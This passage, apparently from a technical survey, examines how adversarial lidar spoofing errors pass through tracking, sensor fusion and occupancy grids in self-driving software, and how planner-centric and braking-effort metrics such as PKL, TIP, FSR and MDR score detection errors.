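| *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking* | Needs at least 5 detections and a track at least 0.5 seconds old; loses the track after 0.2 seconds without a detection | Loses its track after 0.5 seconds without a detection |

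Rules like these handle brief errors well. A phantom that appears in a single frame soon disappears, and a car that the detector misses once stays on the list. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) suggests that a test need not count one missed frame in the middle of a track as a false negative if someone can prove that the miss is irrelevant to the driving task. Jia and colleagues calculate that, with the 60-frame setting, an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in more than 98% of frames to make the tracker lose an object.

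The amount of protection depends heavily on the settings. If a detector misses a car with probability $p$ in each frame, independently, the average number of frames until it has missed the car $n$ times in a row is

$$N = \frac{1 - p^n}{p^n(1 - p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.9, it takes about 7 frames on average to get five misses in a row, so a tracker like *aUToTrack* would lose the car almost at once. Getting sixty in a row takes about 5,550 frames, or three minutes at 30 frames a second, so the same miss rate is nearly harmless for a tracker that drops a car only after sixty misses in a row. The graph's fixed limit of 90% therefore looks arbitrary.

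The 2024 simulations by Sato and colleagues point the same way, since timing randomisation made missed detections rarer but prevented hardly any collisions.

According to *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), trackers typically assume that detection errors occur at random over time, but real errors can persist. A half-hidden car, for example, will probably still be half hidden in the next scan. The paper proposes a tracker that allows for misses and false detections that persist.

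The same rules prolong an error once it is in the tracker. With the settings that Jia and colleagues describe, a phantom stays on the list for two seconds after its last false detection, during which a car moving at 12 metres a second covers 24 metres. A real car that has lost its track also has to qualify for a new one, which takes at least half a second with the 2026 tracker. In *aUToTrack*, one miss during the trial period removes the new track, so a detector that finds the car only in every second or third frame may never give the planner a stable track.

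A track that survives a missed detection can also be wrong. Suppose the self-driving car follows another car 20 metres ahead, both travelling at 15 metres a second. The detector loses the car in front just as that car starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. A tracker that assumes constant speed correctly keeps the car on its list, but after two seconds it still places the car 20 metres ahead, when the car is actually 8 metres ahead and has slowed to 3 metres a second. The track therefore doesn't show the planner that it needs to brake.

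No tracker setting avoids both missed cars and phantom objects. Keeping tracks longer protects against missed cars but also makes phantoms persist. Requiring more evidence for new tracks filters out phantoms but makes the tracker more likely to miss real cars.

### What a camera adds

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested on systems that combine sensors. In one of the larger tests of such systems, Hallyburton and colleagues compared three detectors that use lidar alone with five systems that also use a camera. The five combine the data in three ways: some use the camera's detections to guide the search in the point cloud, some merge the features that separate networks compute from each sensor, and one, Apollo, detects objects with each sensor separately and merges the results.

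False cars that appeared only in the lidar data succeeded less than about 5% of the time against three of the four camera-lidar systems tested, even without any special defence. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the weakness of the fourth, EPNET, to its ordinary error rate, since nearly 40% of the objects it reports on unaltered KITTI scans are false. Adding a camera evidently doesn't guarantee protection if the detector already reports many false objects.

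All eight systems were vulnerable when the false points were consistent with the camera image. The team simulated more than 75 million cases for the seven systems other than Apollo. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one variation of the attack made the detector report a false object. With six of the seven detectors, about half of the real cars at 35 metres were missed in at least one variation. These figures are the share of cars for which at least one of many attempts worked, so they are much higher than the success rate of a typical attempt would be.

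The defences described earlier did not help much, because they check for inconsistencies that these false points mostly did not create. Of the attacks that had succeeded against PointPillars, 100% still worked with CARLO in place, 90% with sequential view fusion and 91% with Shadow-Catcher. Shadow-Catcher also rejected 68% of real objects, which would make it unusable on a road.

Hallyburton and colleagues then examined the later stages. Their tracker rejected any detection too far from an object's predicted position. In a scene at a junction, it still accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds, and the resulting track predicted a collision just over a second later. In a motorway scene at 25 metres a second, one second of false detections made the car in front appear to pull away, although the gap had not changed. Adaptive cruise control would respond by speeding up. A count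 of phantoms and missed cars would not describe this dangerous error well, because the tracker still lists the car and only its motion is wrong.

Both scenes fit the graph's rule that tracking and prediction can make a detection error worse, but they are two chosen examples, and neither included a planner. In a separate test, Apollo braked hard for a phantom, but the team had to edit recorded scans, run Apollo on them and replay its commands in a simulator. The laser experiments used a stationary VLP-16 lidar and a stationary laser.

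Across the two sets of results, the same systems rejected nearly all the false cars that conflicted with the camera and accepted many that did not conflict with it. "Lidar dominates" therefore seems too simple as a condition, because whether the lidar prevails depends on the particular error as well as the system's design.

### Mirrors and Autoware's occupancy grid

Reflections can also create or hide objects. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to redirect a lidar's own pulses and traced the effects through Autoware.AI on a real test car, with CenterPoint as the detector. Weak reflections produced a phantom that CenterPoint labelled "unknown" with low confidence, but the later programs still treated it as an obstacle. Stronger reflections produced a phantom that CenterPoint labelled a car with 65% or 74% confidence.

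The phantom also appeared in the occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground around the car into cells and marks each as occupied or free. Autoware builds this map from several scans, so the false cells stayed in it as the car moved. If a planner uses both the grid and the list of detected objects, rejecting a false box would not be enough, because the cells under it would still be marked as occupied. The graph has no specific node for this error, only a general "mapping error" node under localisation.

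When a mirror hid a real traffic cone, the grid had the opposite error. It showed the cone's location as free space, not as an area without data, so a program that looks for gaps in the lidar's coverage would have found none there.

With Autoware driving at 8 kilometres an hour, the car stopped unnecessarily for the phantom. Depending on when the phantom appeared, it stopped abruptly at the last moment, in the middle of a turn or well before it. Yahia and colleagues write that this happened in every successful attack, but they don't say how many attempts failed. They also didn't let Autoware drive towards the hidden cone, so the test shows a false map but doesn't show a collision.

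In a simulation of the phantom, the self-driving car slowed from just over 25 kilometres an hour to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. The car behind used only basic distance-keeping software, so the collision is weak evidence of how a human driver or a better system would respond.

Yahia and colleagues propose checking the lidar against other sensors. In their test, a thermal camera showed no temperature difference where the lidar had measured the phantom. It also showed the mirror in front of the cone as a cool surface on the warmer road. The paper gives example images but no false-alarm rate, and on a hot day there may be too little contrast. An ordinary camera has a similar problem, because in the dark it can miss a real car that the lidar measures clearly.

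### How much weight the graph can bear

Zhang and colleagues describe their levels as mainly qualitative and not intended as exact measurements. The graph can therefore show a requirement that can block an attack, such as the phantom having to be close, but not how often an error gets through. If fusion passed on 5% of false detections in one car and 95% in another, the graph could use the same arrow for both. A developer could measure the share of errors that survives each stage, but would have to do so for each system and situation. Multiplying these shares would also be misleading if the same scans tend to cause problems at every stage.

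The team built the graphs by hand, so the levels depend on judgement. To check the graphs, the team asked 15 experts in autonomous vehicle security to review one each, for a paper they had written or knew well. The reviews covered 13 of the survey's 38 attack categories. On each of six aspects, including the paths and their conditions, at least 90% of the experts rated their graph correct or largely correct. All of them found the description of the paths sufficient, but only 53% found the treatment of uncertainty sufficient. Most (73%) thought an expert could draw such a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour.

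With 15 people, "at least 90%" means at least 14, and the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 15 starts at about 68%. The experts were well placed to judge whether a graph matched its paper, but their approval is much weaker evidence that an attack would work on a real car. If a paper overstates its results, an accurate graph of it will too. A stronger test would have been to ask several experts to draw the same graph independently and compare the levels they chose.

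Similarly, the team had large language models draw graphs from the papers without a finished example to copy. The team judged about 65% to 70% of these graphs to be free of structural errors. This suggests that the method is clear enough for others to follow, although the models were given the same definitions and their graphs could reflect the team's assumptions.

The graph also leaves out end-to-end driving networks, because its rules are written for separate programs that pass objects and tracks to each other. Some end-to-end systems have similar internal stages, and the graph might still help researchers choose what to test in them. In a network that goes straight from sensor data to a path, there may be no track for an error to enter and no point where one sensor clearly dominates, so researchers have to measure the change in the path itself.

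## Scoring detectors by the change in the planned path

Missing a car in the lane ahead can lower AP by no more than missing one parked across the road. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes using a planner to tell such errors apart. The method runs the same planner twice on each scene, once with the true boxes and once with the detector's, and measures how much the plan changes. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is 0 for a perfect detector, and higher is worse.

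### Comparing two plans

The planner in this method doesn't choose a single path. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives a probability to every place where the car might be. To compare the two plans, Philion and colleagues use a standard measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

$P(i)$ is the probability of position $i$ when the planner uses the true boxes, and $Q(i)$ is the probability of the same position when it uses the detected boxes. If the two plans are identical, every logarithm is zero, so the total is zero.

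Suppose a car is about to pull away and has only three possible positions two seconds from now. The detector reports a false object, either at the roadside or in the car's lane:

| Position | True boxes | False object at the roadside | False object in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m ahead | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 m ahead | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Not moved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

For the object at the roadside, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.03. For the object in the lane, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 1.17. The second divergence is more than 40 times the first, even though AP could give the two errors the same score.

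PKL adds up the divergences for all the moments that the plan covers:

$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\le t}) \,\parallel\, p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\le t}))\big)$$

$A$ is the detector, $s$ is the sensor data up to now, and $o^*$ denotes the true boxes. The planner $p_\theta$ predicts the car's position $x$ at a time $\Delta$ from now, for $\Delta$ up to a limit $T$.

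An error could also affect how other road users move. Philion and colleagues leave this out by assuming that nobody receives new information while the plan runs, so other drivers can't react to the self-driving car. This makes the score practical to calculate, but a false object that makes the self-driving car brake suddenly gets no extra penalty if the car behind would hit it as a result.

### The learned planner

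The planner is a neural network that takes a top-down picture of the scene, with three map layers (pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks) and the boxes from five moments in the last two seconds. The network divides an area 77 metres square, most of it in front of the car, into 30-centimetre cells. It gives each cell a probability at quarter-second steps, up to about four seconds ahead.

The team trained the model on 1.2 million trajectories of all the labelled cars in nuScenes' training scenes. They tested it on 4,135 trajectories of the car that recorded the data. On average, the model's most likely position was 1.27 metres from the car's real position.

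This network is trained to imitate human drivers, with no explicit objective for avoiding collisions. Its input omits the car's route and the state of the traffic lights, so its prediction of where the car will go at a junction is a guess. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly.

### Which errors change the plan

To check this, the team altered the true boxes in nuScenes by randomly shifting, turning and resizing them, deleting some and adding false ones. Every kind of error worsened both PKL and the benchmark's own measure, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half depends on how accurately the correct boxes give details such as position, size, heading and speed. PKL was more sensitive to heading errors than NDS was, which makes sense because a car's heading helps to predict where it will go.

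The team deleted five vehicles from every scene, choosing them by distance in one test and by speed in another. NDS stayed about the same whichever vehicles were missing, whereas PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. Deleting one object at a time showed that the nearest was not always the most important. To test object injection, the team placed a false object one metre square at each point of a grid around the car. The worst positions were mostly along the path the car was most likely to take.

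With a real detector, MEGVII, the highest PKL came from a false box directly in front of the car. It made a truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the car would stop instead of driving on. In the scene with the lowest PKL, the car was waiting at a light, and several false pedestrians barely changed the plan. Philion and colleagues don't recommend PKL as the only score, because a robotaxi may still need to detect people on the pavement accurately.

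They also compared PKL with human judgement, using 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of artificial errors was more dangerous. People recruited online watched two-second animations and picked the more dangerous set, and 79% of their 730 answers agreed with PKL. Answers about the same scene are not independent, but counting each scene only once still gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 88%.

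These results are good evidence that PKL matches intuition better than NDS when the two disagree, but weaker evidence about safety. The participants judged how dangerous an error looked, and some of their comments suggest that they mistook a false box for a real collision. The comparison may also have put NDS at a disadvantage, because NDS scores whole datasets and the team had to adapt it to short clips.

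In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for the submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. They found that PKL was somewhat correlated with mAP but responded differently to denser traffic and to the self-driving car's own speed.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes reporting both the mean and the median PKL over a dataset. The two differ greatly when errors are rare, as in a brief spoofing attack. If ten scans out of 1,000 have a PKL of 100 and the rest have 0.1, the mean is 1.1 but the median is 0.1.

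### When a changed plan is harmless

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in the plan may not match the harm it does. A falsely detected cone may send the car on a long detour that wastes only a few seconds. If the detector puts a real cone slightly out of place, the path may change only slightly, but the car may hit the cone. A score based on the change in path would rate the detour as the worse error. If the car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it switch sides moves the path by metres but does almost no harm.

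PKL can also be high because of positions where the car is unlikely to go. Suppose the planner gives a position a probability of 1% with the true boxes and one in a billion with the detected ones. That position adds 0.01 × ln(10,000,000), or 0.16, to the score. This is about six times the whole divergence for the roadside object in the earlier example, although the car would almost certainly not have gone there in either case. Li and Yang found this effect in nuScenes scenes where the car's best action was to stay still regardless of the detections.

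PKL depends on the planner. Two planners can react differently to the same false box, so Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners. Scores would be comparable if everyone used the same planner, for example through the software package described in *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence*. But they would then measure how errors affect that planner, not necessarily the one in a particular car.

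### Errors that affect the choice between actions

Li and Yang's alternative, called TIP after the title of their paper, measures how an error changes the expected utilities that the planner uses to choose an action. Many planners assign each action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$ in each possible state of the world $s$, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. A collision might have a utility of −10 and hard braking −5.

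Let $a^*$ be the best action given the true state of the world, and $a$ any alternative. If $q$ is the probability distribution over states that the detector's output implies, the planner's preference for $a^*$ is

$$\xi(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[U(s,a^*)] - \mathbb{E}_q[U(s,a)]$$

The planner prefers $a^*$ as long as $\xi(q)$ is positive. If $p$ is the true distribution and $\Delta U(s) = U(s,a^*) - U(s,a)$, the detector's error changes the preference by

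$$\Delta\xi = \xi(q) - \xi(p) = \int \big(q(s) - p(s)\big)\,\Delta U(s)\,ds = \langle q - p,\ \Delta U\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which extends the dot product of two arrows to functions. Just as an arrow has a part that points in a given direction and a part at right angles to it, the error $q - p$ has a part along $\Delta U$:

$$e_{\text{critical}} = \frac{\langle q - p,\ \Delta U\rangle}{\lVert \Delta U\rVert^2}\,\Delta U$$

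Li and Yang call this the planning-critical error. The rest is the planning-invariant error, which does not affect the preference between these two actions.

In the paper's example, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the centre line, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 metre to the left. Given the true position, driving on has a utility of 0 and hard braking has a utility of −5, so the preference for driving on is 5. Given the detected position, the utility of driving on falls to −10 and the preference to −5, so the car brakes. By squared size, one third of the error is planning-critical and two thirds are planning-invariant. If the detector had placed the cone between 1 and 2 metres to the left, it would still have been wrong by a metre, but the whole error would have been planning-invariant because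 the cone would have been clear of the car.

A planning-critical error does not always change the action. If the preference falls from 5 to 1, the car still drives on, but a further error could more easily make it brake. Some errors even raise the preference and make the planner more certain of the right action. The TIP score is the largest fall in preference over all the alternatives that the planner considered:

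$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Delta\xi(a^*, a) \le 0$$

### How TIP and PKL differ in practice

Li and Yang tested the score with the planner from their company's test cars, which drove an average of 111 miles between human interventions. The planner's utility function covers smoothness, distance to obstacles, traffic rules and progress.

In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres a second approached a stationary obstacle that the detector had missed. The PKL score was worse when the obstacle was closer. For a planner that limits braking to keep passengers comfortable, the TIP score was worst at 30 metres, about the distance the car needed to stop. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even if the detector had found it.

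That result shows how much TIP depends on the utility function. With a stopping distance of 30 metres, a car that detected the obstacle at 20 metres would have hit it at about 9 metres a second instead of 14. The lower speed could make a large difference to anyone involved, so a planner that gave enough weight to collision speed might produce a different ranking.

In other scenes, PKL was close to zero but TIP, which is on a different scale, was strongly negative. In one, the car was moving slowly and already braking gently when the detector reported a false vehicle just ahead. The car's planned positions barely changed, so PKL was only 0.8, but the new plan included abrupt braking, and TIP was −115. In another, the detector reported false vehicles on both sides of the car. The car still went straight, with a PKL of 0.2 and a TIP of −62.

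TIP is more convincing in the first of these scenes, because passengers would feel the jolt. In the second, the car does what it would have done anyway. A developer looking for hidden weaknesses would want to know about the second scene, but someone estimating how often detection errors cause trouble on the road might reasonably leave it out.

NDS, PKL and TIP largely agreed on whole detectors, ranking the three in the study in the same order. They differed more during training, when NDS tended to rise through all 15 passes over the training data, while neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. The later training may have improved boxes that made little difference to the planned path.

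Li and Yang also showed ten drivers pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed and asked which scene contained the more serious error. The drivers agreed with TIP in 82% of comparisons with NDS and 61% of those with PKL. The test used 258 pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many were in each comparison. If only a third of them compared TIP with PKL, 61% would be barely distinguishable from an even split. TIP also requires a planner with explicit utilities, so for the 2020 planner Li and Yang had to use the probabilities of its paths instead.

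### Do these scores predict driving?

Human opinion can't show whether a detector with a better score leads to safer driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. Each detector then supplied boxes to the same tracker and the same learned planner, PlanT, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

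To compute the planner-centric scores, the team compared the path PlanT planned from the true objects with the path it planned from the detected and tracked objects. One score is the average distance between the two paths, and the other is the distance between their end points. PKL also measures how far the plan moves, but by comparing probabilities.

The table shows how strongly each score correlates with two results in the simulator. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

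| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP adjusted for heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Schreier and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on planner-centric scores alone. The distances between paths predicted collisions less well than AP, even though they came from the planner that was driving the car. One possible reason is that an average over a whole route gives little weight to a serious error in the second before a crash. Distance also penalizes braking slightly too early as much as braking slightly too late.

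The order of the scores is uncertain, however. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.770 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92, and for 0.903 from about 0.74 to 0.97. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the 16 detectors are really eight pairs. Including half-trained detectors may also have raised all the correlations, because correlations tend to be stronger when the detectors differ more in quality.

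The team also calculated the offline scores from the same simulated drives whose outcomes they were trying to predict. A developer normally has only recordings made by another driver, and scores calculated from those might predict outcomes less well. All the errors were ordinary ones, and AP averages over every object, so even a strong correlation here is weak evidence about an attack that hides one car for three seconds.

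AP weighted by closeness to the car had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions, the highest in the study, although the weighting lowered AP's correlation with the driving score. In town traffic, this simple distance weighting predicted collisions better than the change in the planned path did. It might work less well at motorway speeds.

Offline scores took about four minutes to calculate for each detector, compared with three days of simulated driving.

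### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PKL, sometimes for new purposes. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) retrained the 2020 planner and used it to find hidden road users who matter to the plan. It scored each one's importance as the amount PKL would fall if the car could detect that road user. For example, PKL might be 10 with a pedestrian and a parked van both hidden. If it would fall to 2 with only the pedestrian visible and to 9 with only the van visible, the pedestrian's importance is 8 and the van's is 1.

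The team then used scenes with high PKL to train AI models that interpret images and text. Two models answered questions about the hidden road users with 54% and 57% accuracy, compared with 41% and 43% after training on randomly chosen scenes. But the test scenes were also those with the highest PKL, so they resembled the high-PKL training scenes more than the random ones. The study did not test whether choosing training scenes this way makes driving safer.

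Other recent proposals change the detection score itself. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) restricts AP to visible objects that significantly affect the plan. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation with simulated collision rates was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for a version of NDS with added geometric checks that need no planner. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that weighting errors by uncertainty made offline scores better predictors of driving performance, both in simulation and with a remote-controlled car.

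Tests of complete driving systems also provide evidence against measuring displacement alone. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on recorded data (open-loop testing) with results in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next (closed-loop testing). Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the simulator driving score, where −1 would be perfect. Across eight systems, the correlation was 0.90 for a score that rates the planned path on collisions, near-collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress.

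With so few systems, the difference between the correlations is uncertain, and the two samples and scoring rules were not identical. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% for avoiding collisions, so they differed too little for the lower correlation to show that collisions are unimportant. The driving score also rewards completing the route, so some of its correlation with progress is built in.

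A similar test for a detector would be to plan a path from its boxes and then check that path against the true positions of the other road users. Schreier and colleagues did not include such a score in their comparison.

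## Scoring errors by braking, steering and simulated collisions

Scores that compare planned paths, such as PKL, depend on the planner used. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues instead calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. The calculation needs only recorded positions and speeds, and gives results in physical units.

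The best-known measure of urgency, time-to-collision (TTC), is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car closing at 8 metres a second on an object 25 metres ahead has a TTC of 3.1 seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the measure to Hayward in 1972, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, lists more than 30 alternatives.

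TTC leaves out how hard the car must brake. With three seconds left, a car closing at 5 metres a second is 15 metres away and can avoid a collision by braking at 0.8 metres per second squared. A car closing at 20 metres a second is 60 metres away and must brake at 3.3. TTC also does not distinguish a phantom from a real car, although braking for a phantom is unnecessary and failing to brake for a real car may cause a crash. Kaul and colleagues therefore score the two errors separately.

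### Speed lost to a phantom

False Speed Reduction (FSR) measures how much unnecessary braking a phantom would demand over its lifetime. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at speed $v$ and the phantom, at distance $R$, appears to move at speed $u$. During the system's reaction time $t_r$, the gap shrinks by $(v-u)\,t_r$. The car must then lose the difference in speed within the distance that remains, which in frame $i$ requires braking at

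$$a_i = \frac{(v-u)^2}{2\,\big[R-(v-u)\,t_r\big]}$$

FSR multiplies the average of these values by the phantom's duration:

$$\text{FSR} = N\,T\,\bar{a}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $T$ the time between them and $\bar{a}$ the average required braking.

In the paper's main example, taken from nuScenes, a phantom appears about 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 metres a second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary phantom at that distance would require braking at 8² / (2 × (25 − 2.4)), or 1.4 metres per second squared, which is gentle. The phantom's FSR is large, at 7.2 metres a second, because it lasts 39 frames at half-second intervals, or 19.5 seconds. The average braking required over that time is only 7.2 / 19.5, or 0.37 metres per second squared.

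The phantom can't have been stationary, because the car would have reached it in about three seconds. To stay some 25 metres ahead, it must have moved along with the car, so the gap was hardly closing and the car had little reason to brake. An average braking demand of 0.37 at that distance, however, corresponds to a closing speed of about 4 metres a second, which would close the gap in six seconds. Unless the distance varied much more than the paper suggests, the tracker probably misjudged the phantom's speed.

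FSR can also be higher than the speed a car would actually lose, because the calculation uses the recorded car's speed in every frame, as if the car had not already slowed down for the phantom. The highest value on nuScenes is 200 metres per second (720 kilometres per hour), which equals 20 seconds of braking at the team's maximum of 10 metres per second squared. FSR is therefore more useful for ranking phantoms than for predicting how much speed a car would lose.

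The ranking gives more weight to how long a phantom lasts than to how hard it makes the car brake. In another nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 24 frames and required braking at 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5. One that lasted three frames and required braking at 6.4 m/s² had an FSR of only 9.5, although a passenger or the driver behind would probably find it far more alarming.

### Braking for a missed object

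Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking that a missed object would require in any single frame. Here the calculation includes the object's own acceleration $a_o$, which is negative if it is slowing down. With constant acceleration, the required braking works out as

$$a = \frac{(v-u-a_o t_r)^2}{2\,\big[R-(v-u)\,t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}a_o t_r^2\big]}-a_o$$

and MDR is the largest value of $a$ while the object is missing.

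Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind a missed car travelling at 15 metres per second. If the missed car keeps its speed, the required braking is 0.9 metres per second squared. If the missed car is braking at 2 metres per second squared, the required braking rises to 3.2, although TTC is three seconds in both cases.

The assumption of constant acceleration can also exaggerate the danger. If two cars are travelling at 10 metres a second, 60 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, then under the formula the car behind must also brake at 4.0. In fact, the front car stops after 12.5 metres, so the car behind needs to brake at only 0.7. The estimated acceleration is also sensitive to small errors, because the team calculates it from successive annotated speeds. At ten frames a second, an error of 0.2 metres a second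 in one speed changes the acceleration by 2 metres per second squared.

The paper's example of a missed car comes from Argoverse 2, another set of driving recordings. The detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle directly ahead in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared, then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed and stopped.

That peak is too low for the team to count the miss as critical, even though the car was straight ahead and undetected for 16 seconds. It is low because the recorded car slowed down with the traffic, which a car relying on BEVFusion might not have done. At 8 metres a second, a car 10 metres from a stationary vehicle must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. If it has already slowed to 3 metres a second, it needs only 0.5. Using recorded speeds can therefore make a miss look less serious than it would be on the road,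 but it tends to make a lasting phantom look more serious.

### Steering around an object

The third score, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), measures how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid a collision. The team adapted it from earlier work and applied it to both phantoms and missed objects.

Two vehicles 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres, including a safety margin of half a metre. If the centres are now a distance $d$ apart sideways, the car can move away by another $2.3-d$ metres or cross to the other side, which takes $2.3+d$. LEA uses whichever requires less acceleration:

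$$\text{LEA} = \min_k \frac{2\,\max(0,\ y_k)}{(t_{\text{coll}}-t_r)^2}$$

Here $t_{\text{coll}}$ is the time until the predicted collision, and $y_k$ is the sideways distance for option $k$ after allowing for existing sideways movement. If the vehicles are drifting apart fast enough, LEA is zero.

The missed car in Argoverse 2 was 0.3 metres off centre, so avoiding it required moving another 2 metres sideways. That takes a sideways acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared with 1.7 seconds left after the reaction time, and 4.0 with one second left. The reported values ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 and stayed high even when both vehicles had stopped, which makes no physical sense and results from the way the team predicts collisions.

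### Which objects the car could reach

All three scores apply only to objects that the car might plausibly hit. To select them, Kaul and colleagues calculate an ellipse around each vehicle that covers the positions it could reach by time $\tau$. The ellipse moves at the vehicle's current velocity, and each half-axis grows as

$$\sigma(\tau) = \frac{d}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,\tau^2$$

where $d$ is the vehicle's length or width and $a_{\max}$ the assumed limit on its acceleration in that direction. If the two ellipses overlap within five seconds, the filter keeps the object, and the first overlap gives the collision time for LEA. Because the ellipses grow even around a stationary vehicle, two cars standing in a queue are always about to "collide".

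The filter rarely misses a possible collision, but it also keeps many cases that aren't one. The sideways limit is 2 metres per second squared, so after three seconds the ellipse for a car 1.8 metres wide extends 9.9 metres to either side. Two cars driving level with each other therefore count as a collision risk even when they are 19 metres apart. After five seconds, they could be more than 50 metres apart and still count. The filter also has no information about lanes or barriers, so it keeps cars on the opposite side of the road.

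In nuScenes, the broader filter keeps 98% of missed objects and 93% of phantoms. A narrower filter, which moves each vehicle along a single predicted path and checks whether their boxes touch, keeps only 2% of missed objects and 1% of phantoms. However, it can overlook a collision that would happen if one of the vehicles turned or changed lane.

### Three detectors on two datasets

Kaul and colleagues scored three systems on the validation scenes of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The first combines the lidar detector MEGVII with AB3DMOT, a tracker that estimates each object's speed from its successive positions. The second is CenterPoint, and the third is BEVFusion, which also uses cameras. They counted each phantom or missed object as one error for as long as it lasted. The table gives the results for cars in nuScenes, with MDR totals in metres per second squared and FSR totals in metres per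 second.

| System | Missed cars | Phantom cars | Total MDR | Total FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 36,239 | 7,550 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 40,172 | 8,247 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 3,440 | 9,766 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its total FSR was a third lower because its phantoms required less braking on average. Precision alone would not show this difference in braking. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had the higher total FSR, at 12,025 compared with 5,315 for AB3DMOT, so neither is clearly better.

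BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars. Part of that difference may come from the confidence threshold, which the team set at 0.1 for every detector. The detectors assign confidence differently, so the same threshold can remove more boxes from one than from another. Comparing them at equal recall would be fairer, but the team would have had to rebuild all the tracks at many thresholds.

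### How many errors are critical

The team sorts errors into four levels:

| Level | MDR (m/s²) | FSR (m/s) | LEA (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Moderate | 2–4 | 1–2.5 | 1–2 |
| Critical | 4–6 | 2.5–5 | 2–4 |
| Imminent | above 6 | above 5 | above 4 |

The MDR limits follow an existing scale for braking, from comfortable to emergency. For FSR, the team refers to a limit of about 3.5 metres a second that Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme, uses for false emergency braking. The highest LEA level starts where a vehicle might begin to roll over.

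Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fall below the critical thresholds, but the counts in their results give 68% to 81% for missed objects and 87% to more than 99% for phantoms, depending on the detector, dataset and class. The text also puts 70% to 84% of the missed objects in nuScenes at the safe level. The counts imply that only 68% to 79% fall below the critical threshold, which is higher than the safe one, so the two ranges can't both be right. These discrepancies affect the exact percentages but not the general finding that most errors are minor.

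The choice of filter matters much more. With the ellipses, nuScenes contains 2,946 critical misses and 12,562 critical phantoms. With the narrower filter, those numbers fall to 47 and 99, so well over 99% of errors would be non-critical. About 90% of the missed cars classed as critical with the ellipses are outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The large number of critical misses therefore comes mostly from the filter, as the team acknowledges.

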